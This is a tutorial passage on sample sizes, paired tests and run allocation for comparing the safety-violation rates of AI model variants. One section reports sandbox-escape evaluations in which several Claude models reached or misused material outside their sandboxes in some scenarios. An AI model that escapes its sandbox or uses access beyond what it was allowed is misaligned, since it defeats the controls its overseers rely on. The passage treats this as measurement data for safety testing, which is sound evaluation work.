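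If B really is safer, the difference varies around the true gap instead, and the developer wants it to clear the threshold most of the time. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, the gap must therefore exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors. This number is $z_{\text{power}}$. Both conditions hold when the gap equals $(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})\,s$, and solving for n gives

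$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2 \,\bigl(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

For A and B, this is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs of each. With that many runs, the standard error is 0.71 points and the threshold is 1.4 points, which is 0.6 points below the true gap of two points.

The factor 7.85 assumes a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. For 90% power it rises to 10.5, and the comparison of A and B needs about 1,520 runs of each. For 90% power at a 1% level it is 14.9, which means about 2,160 runs of each. The calculations in the opening section used a one-sided threshold of 1.645, because a developer who asks only whether B is safer than A doesn't need to limit false claims that A is safer. With that threshold and 80% power, the factor is 6.18 and about 900 runs of each are enough. Testing all four candidates against A raises the chance of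 at least one false positive. If the developer divides the two-sided 5% equally among the four tests, each needs a stricter threshold, and the comparison of A and B takes about 1,620 runs of each at 80% power.

The middle term adds the variance of a single run of each variant. When both rates are low, it is close to $p_1 + p_2$. The gap is squared, so it usually affects the number of runs most, and it is also the number the developer knows least about. The sensible value to enter is δ, the smallest difference that matters, chosen before the test. A developer who plans for a two-point gap but tests C, which is only one point safer than A, has about a 25% chance of confirming that difference with 1,140 runs of each variant.

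The table gives the runs needed per variant at a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.

| Higher violation rate | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,800 | 2,320 | – | – |
| 4% | 22,700 | 5,300 | 1,140 | – |
| 10% | 55,200 | 13,500 | 3,210 | 430 |
| 20% | 99,500 | 24,600 | 6,040 | 900 |
| 50% | 157,000 | 39,200 | 9,800 | 1,560 |

A gap of one point is cheaper to detect at low rates, because low rates are less noisy. But developers often think in proportions, and then the pattern reverses. Confirming that a candidate has *half* the violation rate of the current model takes about 430 runs of each at 10%, 1,140 at 4% and 2,320 at 2%. Each time the starting rate halves, the number of runs roughly doubles. (Below about one in a thousand, the bell curve is a poor guide and other methods work better.)

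If the developer dropped the other three variants and split all 10,000 runs equally between A and C, the comparison would have 78% power.

All these numbers assume independent runs. With five wordings of each request, as in the earlier example, the design effect of 2.2 raises the number of runs needed from 1,140 to about 2,500.

### Three sandbox scores

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported for Help Net Security in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting…*. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from more than 1,800 scenarios that test whether a model escapes its *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and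 the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

If these scores were the true rates, the formula would require the following numbers of independent runs:

| Comparison | Rates | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 3.1% and 3.3% | about 120,000 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 | 3.1% and 5.1% | about 1,540 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 | 3.1% and 39% | 17 |

With one run in each of 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have used outside material about 56 times and Opus 5.5 about 59 times. The standard error of the difference would be 0.59 percentage points, three times the difference. The data would be compatible with anything from Opus being safer by 1 point to Mythos being safer by 1.4 points, so this score is not a sound basis for choosing between them. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is ten times as large, and 1,800 independent runs of each model would be enough to establish it.

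The 17 runs for Mythos 5 are too few for the formula to be reliable, because it assumes that failure counts follow a bell curve. Mythos 5.2 would average only about half a failure in 17 runs, and counts that small don't follow one. *Fisher's exact test* avoids this approximation. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the models were equally safe. With 17 runs of each model, five failures against none is significant at the 5% level, but four against none is not. If the true failure rates are 3.1% and 39%, the test has only a 68% chance of confirming the difference with 17 runs of each. Reaching 80% takes only four more runs of each, for a total of 21 per model.

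The number of runs needed depends heavily on which outcome is measured, as results from Anthropic's newer sandbox test, Siren, show. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. Faisal reports that recent Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of cases, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. Telling 21% from 32% takes about 250 runs of each model, while telling 0.6% from 1.6% takes about 1,700.

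Siren has just over 1,700 scenarios, but they come from only 26 sandboxes, about 65 to each, and a model that misuses the contents of one sandbox may do so in many variations of it. If the correlation between scenarios from the same sandbox is just 0.02, the design effect is 2.3 and the number of runs needed rises from 1,700 to about 3,900, more than Siren has. Also, 0.6% and 1.6% are the lowest and highest of four scores, and picking the two extremes after seeing the results makes a large difference more likely to be luck.

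### Counting only the disagreements

The developer can reduce these numbers with a paired comparison. When each variant gets one yes-or-no score per prompt, the standard analysis is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the two variants' scores differ.

Suppose that A and B, with rates of 4% and 2%, share many of their failures:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
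|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 95.5% of prompts | 0.5% |
| **A unsafe** | 2.5% | 1.5% |

When both variants are safe on a prompt, or both unsafe, the prompt doesn't help to show which is safer. The other 3% of prompts do. If A and B were equally safe, each disagreement would be as likely to go against one as the other, like the toss of a coin. So the tester counts the prompts where only A was unsafe, calls this number b, counts those where only B was unsafe, calls this c, and asks whether the split is too uneven for a fair coin. For large counts the test statistic is

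$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. For small counts the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The number of prompts needed is close to

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2 \times D}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where D is the share of prompts on which the variants disagree. (The variance of the difference is strictly D − gap², which makes n very slightly smaller.) If the two variants failed independently of each other, D would be 5.8% and the formula would give the same 1,140 as before. With D at 3%, the developer needs about 590 prompts. Each prompt goes to both variants, so the total falls from about 2,280 runs to 1,180.

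On 590 prompts the developer should expect about 15 where only A is unsafe and 3 where only B is. The statistic is then 144/18 = 8, and the exact probability of a split at least this uneven, if the variants were equally safe, is 0.8%. The test uses only these 18 prompts, so it is worth reading them all to check the judge's scoring. If the judge wrongly marked A as unsafe on four of them, the count would be 11 to 3 and the exact test would no longer be significant.

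Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by more when the two variants' failures overlap more. In the previous section's example, where B misbehaves half as often as A on the same difficult prompts, D is 4.4% and the developer needs about 860 prompts. D is smallest when B fails only where A also fails, as when B is A plus a filter applied to the same responses. D then equals the gap between the two failure rates, and about 390 prompts are enough. For failure rates of 4% and 2%, pairing can therefore reduce the number of prompts by a factor of about three at most.

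The developer doesn't know D in advance and can estimate it only roughly from a pilot. If D is 3%, a pilot of 200 prompts will show about six disagreements, which is compatible with anything from about 1% to 6%. Planning with the unpaired number of runs is safer, and any benefit from pairing can be treated as extra power. If the developer collects several answers to each prompt, McNemar's test no longer applies directly, and the calculation uses the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences instead of D.

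Pairing wouldn't show a significant difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Allowing for rounding, their scores differ by at most about five of the 1,800 scenarios. The strongest result for Mythos would be five disagreements, all in its favour. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one 6.25% of the time. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, even when all of them favour the same model.

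### Many leaderboard gaps are too small for the benchmark

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on a common set of questions, so their data are already paired. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined whether two such rankings had enough questions to support the gaps they displayed. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect a gap of the displayed size at a 5% significance level with 80% power. If the benchmark has fewer questions than that, the pair counts as unresolved.

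On version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. Kotawala also compared neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, far more than most safety tests have. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved. Treating the test's 14 subjects as groups of related questions raised the number of unresolved pairs to six. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, five or six pairs were unresolved in 99.9% of the repetitions.

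A gap can be statistically significant and still be "unresolved" by Kotawala's standard. Significance requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, while Kotawala's standard requires 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A comparison that only just reaches significance therefore has about half the questions it needs to meet that standard. If the measured gap were the true one, repeating the test would give a significant result only about half the time. In one example, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions. The p-value was 4.9% by the large-sample version of McNemar's test and 5.4% by the exact version, so two reasonable analyses of the same data give opposite answers at the 5% threshold.

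The 2.8 standard is demanding for results already collected, and Kotawala doesn't use it to argue that any ranking is wrong. Putting an observed gap into a sample-size formula is also a weak method, because the gap is partly due to chance. Close neighbours on a leaderboard may look further apart than they are, and the formula then gives too few questions. A developer planning a safety test avoids this by fixing δ beforehand.

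Across the audit's 40 comparisons on real data, the number of questions given by the unpaired formula was a median of 2.15 times the number a paired test needed, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. To check the formula itself, Kotawala repeatedly resampled three of the pairs at the recommended number of questions, and the tests achieved close to the intended 80% power. The audit used questions with right and wrong answers. Two models' results may match more or less often on harmful requests, so a developer shouldn't use the 2.15 figure for a safety test without a pilot.

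Kotawala warns that multiplying the number from a calculator for unpaired tests by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, works only if the calculator includes the noise of both models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with ρ = 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 questions, but the result is 515 if the calculator includes only one model's noise. A tester can check a calculator by entering these accuracies, which should give an unpaired number of about 1,470 questions for each model.

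### Whether to split the runs equally

So far both variants have had the same number of runs. But A's score is noisier than B's, so it might seem better to give A more of them.

*On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proved that, for measurements that follow a bell curve with known standard deviations, the best split of runs is in proportion to those standard deviations. The standard deviation of a single run is 0.196 for A and 0.14 for B, so A should get 58% of the runs. This reduces the total from about 2,280 to 2,210, or by under 3%. For A and C the saving is half a percent. Variants with similar violation rates have similar standard deviations, so an unequal split saves the smallest share of runs in the comparisons that need the most. For Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5, an unequal split would save 18%, but that is only about six runs.

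An unequal split also loses some of the benefit of pairing, because the extra runs of A can't be paired with runs of B. A developer who can pair runs should run both variants the same number of times.

The tester could instead use an *adaptive* split, choosing which variant to run next based on the results so far. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that this offers little over equal numbers and advised equal sampling in practice, though they noted that equal sampling isn't strictly optimal. In *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2024) later proved a stronger result for two options with yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed total number of runs.

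They measure an algorithm by how fast its chance of picking the worse variant shrinks as the total number of runs, T, grows. For large T this chance falls roughly like $e^{-gT}$, so a larger g is better. With equal sampling,

$$g = -\ln\left(\sqrt{p_1 p_2} + \sqrt{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}\right)$$

For rates of 4% and 2%, g is about 0.00177, so every additional 1,300 runs (650 of each variant) divides the chance of a wrong pick by about ten. The fixed split that maximizes g gives A 53% of the runs, but it raises g by only 0.3%. It differs from the 58% above because the chance of very rare errors depends on the far tails of the two distributions, where the bell curve is inaccurate. The tester couldn't be certain of choosing this split, since it depends on the unknown rates.

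The theorem covers every algorithm, adaptive or not. If an algorithm's chance of error shrinks faster than that of equal sampling for one pair of different rates, it shrinks more slowly for some other pair.

The proof relies on the case where the two variants look alike. With true rates of 4% and 2%, equal sampling is most likely to go wrong when both observed rates happen to be about 2.8%. Wang and colleagues show that an algorithm which is never worse than equal sampling must split its runs almost evenly when the two true rates are nearly the same. If it favoured one variant there, it would do worse than equal sampling for some pair of rates. The algorithm therefore also samples A and B about evenly when chance makes them look alike. It gets the same misleading data as equal sampling with about the same probability, so its probability of error can't fall any faster as runs are added.

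This is a good reason not to build an elaborate adaptive scheme for two variants, but it doesn't rule out every improvement. The theorem is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes how fast the chance of error shrinks as the number of runs grows without limit. It gives little information about the chance of error at any particular budget. With 2,000 runs each of A and B, $e^{-gT}$ is about 0.08%, while the actual chance that B looks worse is about 0.01%. Two algorithms with the same g could have error rates that differ by a similar factor. Wang and colleagues' result also concerns picking the better variant, not certifying it at a stated error level, and it assumes a fixed number of runs. Stopping early when the evidence is clear can save far more runs than changing how they are split between A and B.

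The theorem also requires the algorithm to do well for every possible pair of rates, including 50% against 90%, but a developer usually knows something about the rates beforehand. If an earlier test produced 5,000 runs of A, about 450 new runs of B are enough to detect the difference between 4% and 2% at the usual settings. If A's rate were known exactly, B would still need about 385 runs. Both sets of runs must use the same judge and prompts from the same population, or the comparison will mix a change in the test with a change in the model.

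The theorem also doesn't include the cost of each run. If a run of B costs four times as much as a run of A because B reasons at length, the cheapest design with the same power as 1,140 runs of each uses about 1,830 runs of A and 650 of B. It costs 22% less than the equal split.

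## Splitting a fixed budget among several variants

With two variants, splitting the runs unevenly barely reduces the number needed, but with five, equal shares waste many runs, because E, which is plainly worse than B, gets as many as C, which is hard to tell from B. If the developer knew the true rates and moved runs from the weak variants to B and C, the chance of picking the wrong variant would fall from about 2% to about 0.5% with the same 10,000 runs.

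### Equal shares and the least favourable case

Bechhofer's 1954 procedure gives every variant the same number of runs, n, and picks the one with the best score. To find n, he assumed that every run has the same known variance, σ², and worked from the case in which a mistake is most likely. If the best variant leads by at least δ, that case is when it leads every rival by exactly δ, because a rival further behind is less likely to get the best score by chance. Bechhofer called this the least favourable configuration. Hong and colleagues go through the derivation.

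The difference between the best variant's score and one rival's has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The rival wins if luck moves that difference by more than δ, which is $\delta\sqrt{n/(2\sigma^2)}$ standard errors. With five variants there are four rivals, and the tester needs all four to fail. Let h be the number of standard errors that the luckiest of the four exceeds only 5% of the time. Setting $\delta\sqrt{n/(2\sigma^2)}$ equal to h and solving for n gives

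$$n = \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For five variants h is about 2.16. Splitting the 5% equally among the four rivals would raise h to 2.24 and require 8% more runs. The lower value is enough because all four comparisons share the random error in the results for B, the best variant. When B does worse than usual by chance, it tends to fall behind several rivals at once, and that still counts as only one mistake.

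At a violation rate of 4%, a single run has variance σ² = 0.0384. For five variants, the formula gives about 3,600 runs of each variant (18,000 in total) for a δ of one point, and about 900 of each (4,500 in total) for two points. With ten variants, h rises only to 2.42, so each variant needs 25% more runs, but the total is 2.5 times as large because there are twice as many variants.

The developer's 2,000 runs of each variant guarantee at least a 95% chance of picking the best one if it leads by at least 1.34 points. B leads by only one point, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the developer would still pick B about 98% of the time. This case is easier than the worst case because three of B's four rivals are more than one point behind, and because results for B and C are less noisy than those for a variant with a 4% rate.

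Rinott extended the procedure in 1978 to variances that are unknown and unequal. The tester first makes a small batch of $n_0$ runs of each variant and calculates its sample variance, $S_i^2$. The total for variant i is then

$$N_i = \max\left(n_0,\; \frac{h_R^2 S_i^2}{\delta^2}\right)$$

The constant $h_R$ is somewhat larger than $\sqrt{2}\,h$ to allow for errors in the estimated variances, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the first batch grows. With a large first batch and a δ of one point, the five variants would need about 17,000 runs in total, including 1,800 for B and 5,300 for E. Rinott's rule accounts for how noisy a variant is but not how well it is doing, so the worst variant gets the most runs.

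### Deriving the OCBA split

Chen's optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) also uses the gaps, and splits a fixed budget to minimize the chance of a wrong pick.

The exact chance of a wrong pick has no simple formula, so *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from an upper limit. The chance that at least one rival beats the best variant, b, is at most the sum of each rival's chance of beating b.

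$$P(\text{wrong pick}) \le \sum_{i \ne b} \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{gap}_i}{s_i}\right), \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b}$$

Here Φ(−x) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard errors below its centre.

At the best split, one extra run must lower this sum by the same amount, λ, whichever variant gets it. Otherwise the tester could improve the split by moving a run. An extra run of rival i lowers $s_i^2$ by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$ and affects no other comparison. An extra run of the best variant lowers every $s_i^2$ by about $\sigma_b^2/n_b^2$. Let $d_i$ be how much the chance of losing to rival i falls for each unit taken off $s_i^2$. Then $d_i\sigma_i^2/n_i^2 = \lambda$ for each rival, and $(\sum d_i)\,\sigma_b^2/n_b^2 = \lambda$ for the best. Substituting the first into the second gives the best variant's share:

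$$n_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne b} \frac{n_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

The division among the rivals needs two approximations. With a large budget, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rival with the smallest $\text{gap}_i^2/s_i^2$, so the best split makes this ratio the same for all of them. If the best variant also has far more runs than any rival, its own noise hardly matters and $\sigma_b^2/n_b$ can be dropped. What remains is

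$$n_i \propto \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\text{gap}_i^2}$$

A rival twice as far behind therefore needs a quarter of the runs, if the noise is the same.

| Variant | Gap to B | Variance ÷ gap² | Share | Runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 96 | 12% | 1,240 |
| B | – | – | 33% | 3,330 |
| C | 1 point | 291 | 37% | 3,750 |
| D | 2 points | 96 | 12% | 1,240 |
| E | 4 points | 35 | 5% | 450 |

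To get the chance of a wrong pick down to the same 0.5% with equal shares, the developer would need about 16,500 runs.

### How fast the error shrinks

In 2004 Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja proved that with several variants, as with two, the chance of a wrong pick after T runs falls roughly like $e^{-gT}$ for any split fixed in advance. Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Finite Budget Allocation Improvement in Ranking and Selection*, restate the theorem and its form for bell-curve measurements. If variant i gets a share $w_i$ of the runs, then

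$$g = \min_{i \ne b} \frac{\text{gap}_i^2}{2\left(\sigma_i^2/w_i + \sigma_b^2/w_b\right)}$$

In the running case, dividing the error by ten takes about 11,200 more runs with equal shares, 6,300 with the OCBA shares, and 5,600 with the split that maximizes g. That split gives B 36% of the runs, C 43%, A and D 9% each, and E 3%. It differs from the OCBA shares because they rest on the assumption that the best variant gets far more runs than any rival, and here the rival C gets more than B.

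At 10,000 runs, the split with the largest g does worse than OCBA, with about a 0.8% chance of a wrong pick against 0.5%. This is because g depends only on the rival most likely to beat B. Maximizing g makes all four rivals equally likely to beat B, at 0.2% each, and the four chances add up. This split overtakes OCBA only at about 30,000 runs, where either one picks wrongly about once in 700,000 tests. Shi and colleagues note more generally that the real error depends on how many close rivals there are, but g does not.

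### Estimating the rates along the way

All these shares depend on the true rates, and a developer who knew those wouldn't need a test. The usual answer is to estimate the rates and correct the split as results arrive. In the version that Hong and colleagues describe, the tester:

1. makes $n_0$ runs of each variant;
2. calculates each variant's score and variance, and treats the current leader as the best;
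3. adds a fixed number of runs to the total and works out, from the OCBA formulas, how many each variant should have had by now;
4. makes the missing runs for every variant that is below its target, and none for those above it;
5. goes back to step 2 until the budget is gone, then picks the variant with the best score.

An ideal plan would choose each run by considering every way the rest of the test could go. Nobody can compute that for a realistic budget, so the algorithm treats each round as if it were the last. It has no stated probability of being right, and the 0.5% in the running case assumes a tester who knew the rates from the start.

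The first batch of runs is the weak point. Wu and Zhou (2018) report in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms* that a common suggestion is 5 to 20 runs of each option, which is far too few when violation rates are a few per cent. Even with 20 runs each, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five variants shows no violations, which makes both its score and its estimated variance zero.

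Suppose E is the only variant with no violations after the initial runs. It becomes the leader, but the formula for the leader's share multiplies by $\sigma_b$, which is now zero, so E gets no further runs. Every other variant already has at least one violation, so its violation rate can't return to zero, and the algorithm picks E. In about 11% of tests, exactly one variant has no violations after the initial runs and it isn't B, so the algorithm is certain to pick wrongly. In another 79%, two or more variants have no violations and the formula divides zero by zero. Rinott's procedure has the same flaw, since it runs no second batch for a variant whose sample variance is zero. Both methods were designed for normally distributed measurements, which almost never produce a sample variance of exactly zero.

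Wu and Zhou found a milder form of the problem even with bell-curve data. If the estimated variances of several options happen to be much too small after the first batch, OCBA can "freeze" them: it gives them no more runs, so it never discovers its mistake. They proved that with K options and a first batch of constant size $n_0$, the chance of a wrong pick is at least a constant times

$$T^{-(K-1)(n_0-1)}$$

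This shrinks more slowly than the exponential rate that equal shares achieve, so equal shares must do better once the budget is large enough. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the exponent. With two options and five first runs of each, doubling the budget divides this minimum by only 16. With five options and 20 first runs of each, the exponent is 76 and the minimum is too small to matter. Wu and Zhou say that equal shares may overtake OCBA only when both are almost always right, which would explain why experiments so often favour OCBA. The fault is more serious with yes-or-no scores, because the 11% in the running case doesn't shrink as the budget grows.

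Their remedy is to make the first batch a fixed fraction of the whole budget. They prove that the error then shrinks exponentially again, though a larger fraction gives better first estimates and leaves less freedom in allocating the remaining runs. For the developer, a first batch of 400 runs of each variant wastes nothing, because even E should get about 450 runs under the ideal split. The chance that B shows no violations in that batch is about 0.03%. It also helps to add one imaginary violation and one imaginary safe run to each variant when estimating its variance, which keeps the estimate above zero. Setting a minimum for the gap also helps, because it prevents a near-tie from using up a whole round.

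After 400 runs of each, C still has an 18% chance of looking better than B. If it does, the algorithm would treat C as the leader and B as its closest rival, but it would still give most of the next runs to those two, which limits the harm.

### Small budgets and unknown variances

OCBA divides the budget in the same proportions whether it is 100 runs or a million. Cao and colleagues tested how much this matters by searching for the best split in a small example. The example has three options with true averages of 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 6.

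| Total runs | Best option | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 200 | 40% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 44% | 40% | 17% |
| OCBA formula, any total | 45% | 44% | 11% |

With 20 runs, the best split almost reverses the usual advice, probably because scores are then nearly all noise. An option with few runs has a more erratic score, which is more often the lowest of the three, so giving the best option only two runs makes it more likely to be picked. A tester can't use this directly without knowing which option is best, but it shows that a rule for large budgets can work badly for a tiny one. Cao and colleagues propose a rule that gives the rivals that are easy to beat more than their OCBA share and the difficult ones less, with a correction that shrinks as the budget grows.

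Shi and colleagues derived a different correction and tested it on 50 options with 1,000 runs in total. When the true averages were evenly spaced and the noise was equal, they picked the best option 30% of the time with equal shares, 56% with OCBA and 58% with the corrected rule. When the averages were drawn at random, the figures were 49%, 81% and 92%. Most of the improvement came from abandoning equal shares, although the correction added 11 percentage points in the second case. The gain is smaller with five variants than with 50, because equal shares waste fewer runs on clearly worse ones.

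Correcting for budget size would make almost no difference in the running example. At 10,000 runs, the OCBA shares come very close to minimizing the upper limit they were derived from. Only E gets slightly too few runs, and giving it a few dozen more would lower the chance of error by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The derivation also treats the variances as known. Du, Gao and Ryzhov (2025), in *Revisiting an Open Question in Ranking and Selection Under Unknown Variances*, showed that the best split really is different when the tester must learn the variances too. In a close approximation to it, a rival's runs are proportional to

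$$\frac{1}{\ln\left(1 + \text{gap}_i^2/\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

instead of $\sigma_i^2/\text{gap}_i^2$. The two nearly agree when the gap is small compared with the noise of a single run. For E, the most distant variant, they differ by 1.4%. Yes-or-no scores also have no separate variance to learn, since it follows from the rate. The work matters more for measurements such as time or cost, and Du, Ryzhov and Gao (2025), in *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance*, supply a sequential procedure for them. It approaches the best split without any settings to tune and without forcing extra runs on neglected options.

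### A different claim needs a different split

OCBA gives A, the current model, only 12% of the runs because A is unlikely to be the safest. This is a poor choice if the developer wants to certify which candidates are safer than A, since every such comparison includes the noise in A's estimate.

Suppose that k candidates get n runs each, A gets $n_A$, and all have the same variance. Each comparison has variance $\sigma^2(1/n_A + 1/n)$, and the total is $n_A + kn$. An extra run of A reduces the variance of every comparison by $\sigma^2/n_A^2$. Giving each candidate one more run reduces it by $\sigma^2/n^2$ but costs k runs. The split is best when the reduction per run is equal, so $1/n_A^2 = 1/(kn^2)$, which gives

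$$n_A = \sqrt{k}\; n$$

This is Charles Dunnett's square-root rule for comparing several treatments with one control. With four candidates, A should get √4 = 2 times as many runs as each candidate, or about 3,330 against 1,670. OCBA's formula for the best variant reduces to the same rule when all the rivals have equal noise and equal shares. Both methods give the extra runs to the variant that appears in every comparison.

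The table compares the three splits, assuming the developer fixes them in advance and runs each of the four tests against A at a one-sided error level of 1.25%. This keeps the chance of any false certificate to at most 5%.

| Split of 10,000 runs | Chance of not picking B as best | Chance of certifying B as safer than A | Chance of certifying C as safer than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.1% | 93% | 30% |
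| OCBA shares | 0.5% | 85% | 26% |
| Dunnett's rule | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Of the three splits, OCBA is the best for selection and the worst for certification, and Dunnett's rule is the reverse. A developer should therefore decide which claim to make before dividing the runs. Equal shares are a reasonable compromise for someone who can't decide, though 10,000 runs are too few to certify C reliably under any split. A developer who chooses a variant with sequential OCBA still needs fresh runs to certify it, because the number of runs each variant got depended on the earlier results.

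### Uneven splits in tests of language models

Zouhar and colleagues tested uneven splits on data from 37 campaigns in the WMT machine-translation competitions of 2023 to 2025. Each campaign covered one language pair in one year, with an average of 15 systems and 570 texts, and together they produced about 290,000 human scores. Because people had already scored every system on every text, they could replay each campaign with a smaller budget and compare the result with the full ranking.

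Their simplest rule first tests every system on five texts. It then draws each system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader gets twice as many evaluations as the runner-up and three times as many as third place. They measured success by a rank correlation in which mistakes near the top count most. This correlation averaged 0.951 for the rule and 0.924 for equal shares. A hypothetical algorithm that could look up the true ranking before choosing each evaluation also got 0.951.

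The researchers prove that the rule is the best for this measure if all systems are equally noisy, but they found that this isn't true of their data. They also tried a rule closer to OCBA. It estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the wrong order and picks the evaluation that should reduce this most, but it did no better, at 0.950.

Sampling by rank suits safety tests because it needs no estimate of variances or gaps. With the true ranking, it would give B 44% of the developer's runs and C 22%, and the chance of a wrong pick would be about 1%, half the chance with equal shares. Every variant keeps some chance of another run, so one that starts with no violations by luck will eventually be tested again. A first batch of five runs per variant would be useless here, though, because A would show no violations in 82% of such batches.

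In this design, every system works through the same list of texts in the same order. A developer can do the same and keep much of the benefit of pairing, even when the variants get unequal shares of the budget. If the variants misbehave only on the same difficult tenth of the prompts, as in the earlier example, using the same list lowers the chance of picking the wrong variant under the OCBA shares from 0.5% to about 0.2%.

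The list must be in random order. When Zouhar and colleagues put the easy texts first, the average correlation for sampling by rank fell from 0.951 to 0.849, because systems with few evaluations had been tested only on easy texts. Using a statistical model to estimate each text's difficulty raised the correlation to 0.903. In a safety test that put the mild requests first, testing of E would stop after 450 of them, and E would look much safer than it is.

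These results come from replays of finished campaigns. In a live campaign, human judges may become stricter as weak systems are dropped and most of the translations they see are good. Human judges in a safety test could shift in the same way. The organizers of WMT's 2026 general translation task have since used dynamic sampling in their live human evaluation.

Choosing a prompt for a fixed model is a similar problem, because variants often differ only in their system prompts. In *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) treat each candidate prompt as an option with a noisy score and a cost per evaluation. They name OCBA among the prominent methods for such problems and use classical budget-allocation algorithms as baselines. Their own method turns each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a model that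 predicts scores from those numbers, so evaluating one prompt also gives information about similar ones. They report higher scores than the baselines in some settings with small budgets. The method is meant for large sets of prompts, where testing each one repeatedly would be impractical. With only five variants, there are few similar prompts to learn from, and the developer's budget covers several hundred runs of each.

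## Dropping weak variants as results come in

The OCBA shares depend on rates that the developer doesn't know. Elimination is a simpler way to move runs away from weak variants. The developer tests all five, drops any that fall clearly behind, and gives the remaining runs to the variants still being tested.

Some elimination procedures guarantee a set error level and continue until one variant is left, however many runs that takes. Others stop after a fixed number of runs, whatever the chance of error is by then.

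### Paulson's triangle

Edward Paulson's procedure of 1964 guarantees an error level. Like Bechhofer's, it assumes that a single run of every variant has the same known variance, σ². Hong and colleagues derive it by comparing the variants in pairs. For K variants, the tester:

1. makes one run of every surviving variant;
2. counts how many more violations each survivor has had than each of the others;
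3. drops any variant that has at least a − λn more violations than some other survivor, where n is the number of runs each has had;
4. repeats this until one variant is left.

The tester chooses λ between 0 and δ, and then

$$a = \ln\left(\frac{K-1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta - \lambda}$$

For five variants, with α at 5%, δ at one point, λ at half a point and σ² at 0.0384, a is about 34. At the start, a variant would need about 34 more violations than another variant to be dropped. This limit falls by one for every 200 runs of each variant and reaches zero after about 6,730. On a graph of the difference in violations between two variants against the number of runs, the upper and lower limits form a triangle lying on its side. The tester keeps running both variants while the difference stays inside the triangle.

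After 1,000 runs each, the limit is about 29. By then, E should have about 40 more violations than B and will probably have been dropped, while A, with about 20 more, will still be in the comparison.

Each pairwise rule is a form of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. If B leads a rival by at least δ, the chance that the comparison with that rival eliminates B is at most α/(K − 1), or 1.25%. Across four such rivals, the total chance of eliminating B is at most 5%.

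If violations arrived at exactly the true rates, the procedure would finish after about 7,900 runs, compared with 18,000 for Bechhofer's equal shares at the same δ. But if several variants stay close together, the procedure can take up to 6,730 runs of each, almost twice Bechhofer's 3,600.

### Kim–Nelson and the gain from shared prompts

Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson adapted this procedure in 2001 to variances that are unknown and unequal. The tester first makes $n_0$ runs of every variant. For each pair, the tester subtracts one variant's score from the other's run by run and calculates the variance of those differences, $S^2$. The limit on the difference in violations is then

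$$\frac{h^2 S^2}{2\delta} - \frac{\delta n}{2}, \qquad h^2 = (n_0 - 1)\left[\left(\frac{2\alpha}{K-1}\right)^{-2/(n_0-1)} - 1\right]$$

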